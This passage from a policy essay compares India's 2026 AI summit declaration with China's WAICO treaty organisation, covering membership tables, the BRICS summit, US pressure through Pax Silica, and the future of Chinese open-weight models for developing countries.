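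Another initiative, the Global AI for Learning Alliance, started with more support. It launched alongside the summit on 17 February and aims to improve education in low- and middle-income countries. According to the consultancy Dalberg (2026), which runs the alliance's secretariat, UNICEF co-leads it and the Gates Foundation provided initial support. India's summit provided the occasion for the launch, but other organisations lead and fund the alliance.

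Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, separately signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Better testing could help a government that wants to use AI in Swahili or Hausa. However, the commitments are voluntary, and South Centre notes that signatories are expected to report progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which is also voluntary.

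### The case for success

The strongest evidence of diplomatic success is that the United States and Britain signed the New Delhi statement after refusing to endorse the Paris one. Singh and colleagues argue that India showed a Global South country could set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad support. They expect the new emphasis on development to be hard to reverse.

South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, published a similar assessment by a New Delhi trade lawyer and one of its own staff. They believe the summit put poorer countries' concerns at the centre of the discussion. They want governments to carry its results into two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which would give the summit's ideas a more permanent forum. An editorial in the Emirati newspaper The National, *The New Delhi Declaration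 will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026), was also enthusiastic.

The Indian think tank CPPR defends the loose design in *India AI Summit*, arguing that countries can choose areas of cooperation that match their capacities and that this flexibility helps a developing country bring others together. This is a fair point, since a small state may want help training workers but have no use for a research network. A binding text would probably also have lost US support.

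But India only partly succeeded in changing the agenda, because it was pushing in a direction that powerful countries already favoured. At the Paris summit, governments had already begun to move away from safety, and the United States and Britain had since renamed their AI safety institutes and focused them more on national security.

### The case against

Kushang Mishra, a doctoral student in sociology at the University of Auckland, makes the fullest criticism of the summit. *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (Mishra, 2026) argues that the declaration lacks enforcement and helps large technology companies regulate themselves. India had spent years demanding sovereignty over its data, but used the summit to seek investment from the same companies. On the sidelines, it also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on the supply of chips, critical minerals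 and AI.

Mishra sees India's agreement with Brazil at the summit as a missed opportunity. Both are large developing countries that want a greater share of the benefits of AI. But Brazil favours rights-based rules and clear duties for technology companies, while India is closer to the American position. In Mishra's view, India could have used the summit to build an alliance of developing countries that would resist American pressure.

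The essay also accepts that India has practical reasons to work with many partners. India needs foreign chips and capital to build its own AI industry, and refusing them would not give other developing countries more computing power. The harder problem is that India offers its technology as a way to avoid dependence while inviting American companies to build so much of its own infrastructure, and other governments may reasonably question this argument.

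Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections, and said AI in India contributed to mass surveillance. An Internet Freedom Foundation analysis that Mishra cites found that inviting students, teachers and small business owners did not lead to more discussion of privacy, rights and equality. Civil society groups had no high-level forum like the closed sessions for governments and chief executives.

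Safety specialists were divided. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, told Nolan that participants had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors" with more urgency than ever, but that these risks did not make it into the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped that these would lead to binding international agreements.

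The declaration's lack of legal force does not by itself make the summit a failure, because the earlier declarations were not binding either. After Bletchley Park, several governments created AI safety institutes with their own staff and budgets. India's platforms need similar backing, which many of the countries they are meant to help cannot easily provide. India will also have less control over whether the platforms stay on the agenda, because Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

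## Are developing countries siding with India, with China or with both?

Most developing countries have not taken sides. China has built the stronger institution, a treaty organisation with 38 signatories, and developers around the world use its AI models. More developing countries have endorsed India's 2026 summit declaration, but doing so required nothing of them. Some governments, including Kenya's, have signed both.

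### What China offers

China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. Under the AI initiative, states that supply AI to others should "respect other countries' national sovereignty", according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). This principle appeals to governments that censor the internet, and probably to some that dislike conditions imposed from abroad.

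China then took the idea to the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty (Basu, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, 2026). China and Zambia chair the group of about eighty countries and UN bodies that put the resolution forward. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan covering safety, computing power, networks, data standards and sustainable development. He also proposed WAICO but gave few details of how it would work.

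In July 2026, President Xi Jinping added an offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union, BRICS and ASEAN, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer in the Indian foreign affairs magazine India's World. The training offer is modest. If China divided the places equally among WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. India already trains officials from developing countries in AI and digital public infrastructure, so China is not the only possible provider.

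### WAICO's rules and members

Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty founding WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The organisation is open to any state and is also meant to widen access to AI, train people and match countries that need technology with suppliers.

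Each WAICO member has one vote on the governing council. If members can't reach consensus, they decide by a two-thirds majority, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* (Сытник, 2026), an article by the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik. If all 38 members voted, 26 could overrule China. The treaty limits WAICO to civilian uses of AI.

These rules are fairly equal on paper, whereas in GPAI a single member can keep an applicant out. But a vote gives a poor country little leverage over the supplier of its technology, and WAICO's headquarters are in China. Sytnik asks whether the organisation will turn the Global South's numerical majority into technological strength or simply extend Chinese influence.

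Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The table follows the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which places Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July |
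|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
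| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Stanciuc reports that the total had reached 38 by 19 August. It was still 38 on 9 November, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called all of them founding members, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). India seems not to have joined since.

The organisation is also still being set up, despite the size of its membership. China's legislature approved the treaty only on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The spokesman described China as the first country to ratify it and said preparations to establish WAICO were continuing. The other 37 signatories had therefore not yet ratified the treaty, which is the step that makes its obligations binding. Signing normally shows only that a government intends to join.

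### WAICO and India's declaration compared

The table compares the 37 named WAICO members with the 90 countries that endorsed India's declaration. It counts Oman, Brunei and the four Central Asian members as doubtful cases, following the earlier treatment of Singapore, the Gulf monarchies and Central Asia.

| | WAICO | 2026 summit declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 90 |
| Clearly Global South | 27 (73%) | 38 (42%) |
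| Doubtful cases | 6 | 8 |
| African countries | 13 | 12 |
| EU members | None | All 27 |
| BRICS members, out of 11 | 7, not including India | At most 10, not including South Africa |

India's declaration has more supporters from the Global South, but WAICO is much more clearly a Global South organisation. The African figures should worry India most, because slightly more African governments signed China's treaty than endorsed India's voluntary statement, even though signing a treaty usually takes more effort.

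At least five countries both signed the WAICO treaty and endorsed India's declaration: China, Kenya and three or more of WAICO's Central Asian members. South Africa, Pakistan, Malaysia and Vietnam signed the treaty but didn't endorse the declaration. So at most 34 WAICO members endorsed it, counting the unnamed thirty-eighth member, and at least 56 of the declaration's endorsers have not joined WAICO. Many of these are rich, but at least 14, including India, clearly belong to the Global South.

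These figures count different levels of commitment. A government that endorsed India's declaration gained no vote and accepted no duties, and no permanent staff will follow up. A WAICO member gets a council seat and works with a secretariat, and it may later have to contribute money or defend decisions it voted for. Leaving a treaty also takes a formal step, while a government can drop a declaration without announcing it. A WAICO signature is therefore better evidence of support than an endorsement of India's text, although the evidence becomes much stronger once the country ratifies.

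But countries can join WAICO without rejecting India. Brazil and Senegal also belong to GPAI, which India chaired. Ethiopia has built its national identity system on software developed in Bengaluru. Ethiopia's technology ministry presented WAICO membership as part of a commitment to AI and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The reported statement does not suggest a choice between suppliers.

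### The BRICS summit in New Delhi

India hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies, on 12 and 13 September 2026. Seven members had already signed the WAICO treaty: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. On the first day, Xi invited BRICS members to join WAICO. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the second day he proposed a China-led open-source AI community in which members would develop and apply large language models together. He also offered training courses and a shared cloud platform.

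BRICS leaders adopted their 2026 declaration on 12 September. Stan reports that it does not mention the Chinese pitch. In it, the leaders call on countries to work together on access to AI resources and to make sure that AI is safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. The wording on access suited India, the host, because access to AI resources was also a theme of its own summit in February.

The omission is weaker evidence against China than it looks. The leaders issued their declaration a day before Xi proposed the open-source community, so they could hardly have welcomed it. The omission of WAICO is more telling because the organisation was already two months old and most BRICS members had signed up. But BRICS works by consensus, so India could have kept WAICO out of the text even if no other member objected.

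The BRICS New Delhi declaration does include some of China's diplomatic language. In the full text, which El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) reproduces, the leaders promise to reform global governance through "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The WAICO treaty contains nearly the same formula. Earlier BRICS declarations used it too, so India was not making a new concession, but the two governments can evidently share a lot of standard wording while disagreeing about institutions.

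Indian newspapers were divided over the open-source proposal. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites the Indian Express as noting that the proposal could give developing countries an alternative to American companies' closed systems, and the Times of India as raising concerns about security and dependence. WAICO's membership total did not change between August and November, so Xi's invitation does not seem to have brought in any new members by then.

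### Why India has stayed out of WAICO

India sent a delegation to the Shanghai conference in July, led by a joint secretary, a senior civil servant below ministerial rank, but did not sign the treaty. This made it the only one of the five original BRICS members outside WAICO. India's government does not appear to have published a reason for not signing.

Analysts have had to guess at the reasons for the decision. India's World attributes it to the state of relations between India and China and to worries about Chinese influence over critical technology. A commentary in The Week, an Indian magazine, suggests that India had security concerns and feared that joining a body presented as an alternative to Western frameworks would complicate its partnerships. Both explanations are plausible, and joining would also have been awkward for a government that offers its own technology as a way to avoid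 depending on China.

The Week's commentator, a fellow at a think tank in Kochi, still thinks staying out of WAICO is risky. He argues that Washington changes its policies too often for India to rely on Western partners, and that "self-isolation" could leave India with little say in international rules. Before the BRICS summit, he asked whether India would have enough influence on AI when so many of its partners had joined WAICO. The declaration suggests it did, at least in a meeting that India chaired and where every member had to agree. India will have no such protection in WAICO, whose members could settle technical standards without it.

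Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. If that works, India could face 38 countries in negotiations that have already discussed their positions without India. WAICO has hardly begun operating, so nobody can yet tell whether its members will vote together.

### Pax Silica and American pressure

India has joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. In *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*, Kotasthane (2026) of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, describes India as "clearly on the Western side" in semiconductors and minerals. He says that about a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, and that the 25 largest companies that design chips without manufacturing them all have design centres there.

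Washington may want countries to choose more clearly. In August Stanciuc reported that American officials were drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. They could still soften the letter or never send it, but a strict rule would cause serious problems for countries that want American chips along with Chinese models and training.

India's membership in Pax Silica could also hurt its appeal to developing countries that want to stay neutral, which may see little difference between joining Pax Silica and trusting an Indian partner that already belongs to it. But a government under American pressure to leave a Chinese system might find an Indian one easier to explain to Washington. India's appeal therefore depends partly on how hard the United States pushes, which India does not control.

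American technology also carries political risks. India's World reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the restriction once further safeguards were in place, but the episode supported the argument that a foreign supplier can cut off access overnight.

### Indonesia's choice

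Indonesia shows why a large developing country might work with both powers. It belongs to BRICS alongside India and China, and to ASEAN, which China has promised a regional AI centre. India has also courted Indonesia, hosting President Prabowo Subianto as guest of honour at its Republic Day in January 2025 and signing a memorandum on digital development with his government during the visit.

Indonesia nevertheless became a founding member of WAICO. Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers to sign, while Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs. This may suggest that Indonesia saw the organisation mainly as a source of technology and investment, though the choice of one official is weak evidence of a government's motives.

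The decision did not require Indonesia to give up anything it had with India. The memorandum remained available, and WAICO members do not have to use Chinese systems. But China was offering a vote in an AI body built around developing countries, and India had no comparable organisation for Indonesia to join. GPAI applicants must accept the OECD's recommendation on AI, and India's summit offered only voluntary platforms.

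This fits Basu's broader argument that developing countries want to work with several powers and dislike ideological disputes. He wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed China's proposed institutions, but the July signings made that claim out of date. He also argued that governments that take Chinese technology or attend Chinese seminars do not necessarily adopt China's view of how to control AI, and that point has held up better.

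Kotasthane is more dismissive. He calls WAICO the Belt and Road Initiative for AI and says its members were already in China's "strategic ecosystem". That description fits Laos and Pakistan well but is less convincing for Brazil, which also belongs to GPAI, and for Vietnam, which disputes maritime territory with China and signed a week after he wrote.

### Could India lead an alternative?

In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Xavier argues that India cannot lead a democratic technology order alone, "arguably not even within the Global South". He thinks India has advantages because its courts and civil society have influenced its technology policy, it supports international cooperation more than the current US government does, and it has no history of attaching European-style conditions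 to aid. But China already leads across the Global South in telecoms, digital payments and smart-city systems.

Xavier also finds contradictions in India's position. India often shuts down the internet, and it has at times sided with China and Russia in UN talks on cybercrime. It belongs to both BRICS and groups of democracies, which makes sense for a country protecting its independence but leaves others unsure what it stands for. He wants India to work with other democracies, above all the United States, but this is the weakest part of his plan because he himself doubts that President Trump shares the necessary priorities.

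Two Chinese analysts discuss another possibility, that India could work with China. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, told Deng that Indian developers could adapt Chinese open-source models to local needs instead of starting from scratch. He named healthcare, manufacturing and training as promising areas. Hu Zhiyong, a specialist on India, thought political mistrust and India's security checks on Chinese technology would make it hard to start real projects. Global Times supports Beijing's position, so Hu's caution is more informative than Xiang's optimism.

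### How long will China's models stay open?

Beijing's effort to lead AI governance would gain little support without models that people around the world want to use, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). In the last week of June 2026, users of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, processed 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with Chinese models, 78 per cent more than with American ones. These figures cover only one marketplace, whose customers can easily switch to cheaper models, so they do not show what governments or most companies use.

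Some Indian startups develop a product on an American model and then switch to a Chinese one to save money, according to India's World. The government's AI programme has been slow to provide Indian alternatives. The government allocated 20 billion rupees to AI for the financial year ending in March 2026 but spent only 3.79 billion, or 19 per cent.

Kotasthane would let Indian companies use any open-weight model, including Chinese ones, while avoiding dependence on Chinese chips. China cannot switch off a model that a company has downloaded and runs itself. A developing country could adopt this policy without signing an agreement, and it could then use Chinese software with less exposure to Chinese control than if it joined WAICO.

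The difficulty is hardware. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes. Just loading it would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, and running it would take more. Smaller models need much less, but a ministry that wants the best ones may end up renting them from a cloud company, possibly a Chinese one, and would then be dependent again.

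Censorship is another concern. Basu warns that a Chinese model, wherever it runs, might suppress material on subjects such as the right to protest. Kotasthane says that downloaded models will answer questions about Tiananmen Square that the versions on Chinese servers block. Whether censorship persists after download probably depends on the model, because developers can build restrictions into the model itself or add them to the service around it. Users can sometimes remove built-in restrictions by further training, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but this takes skill and money.

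China may not keep releasing its best models. Kotasthane predicts that it will impose export controls on them before 1 January 2028, through licences, delayed releases, size limits or restrictions on use. He argues that openness helps China while it is catching up, but that Beijing will grow more protective as AI becomes critical infrastructure. Beijing also has a political reason to restrict the models, since foreigners can use them to discuss what China censors. By September 2026 it was already considering curbs, according to Stan, even as Xi promoted open-source AI to BRICS.

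China also has good reasons not to restrict access to its models. Doing so would damage the main attraction of its offer and make its criticism of American export controls look hypocritical. Users could keep running models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer systems. India could gain if developing countries then looked for another supplier, provided it had models good enough to replace the Chinese ones.
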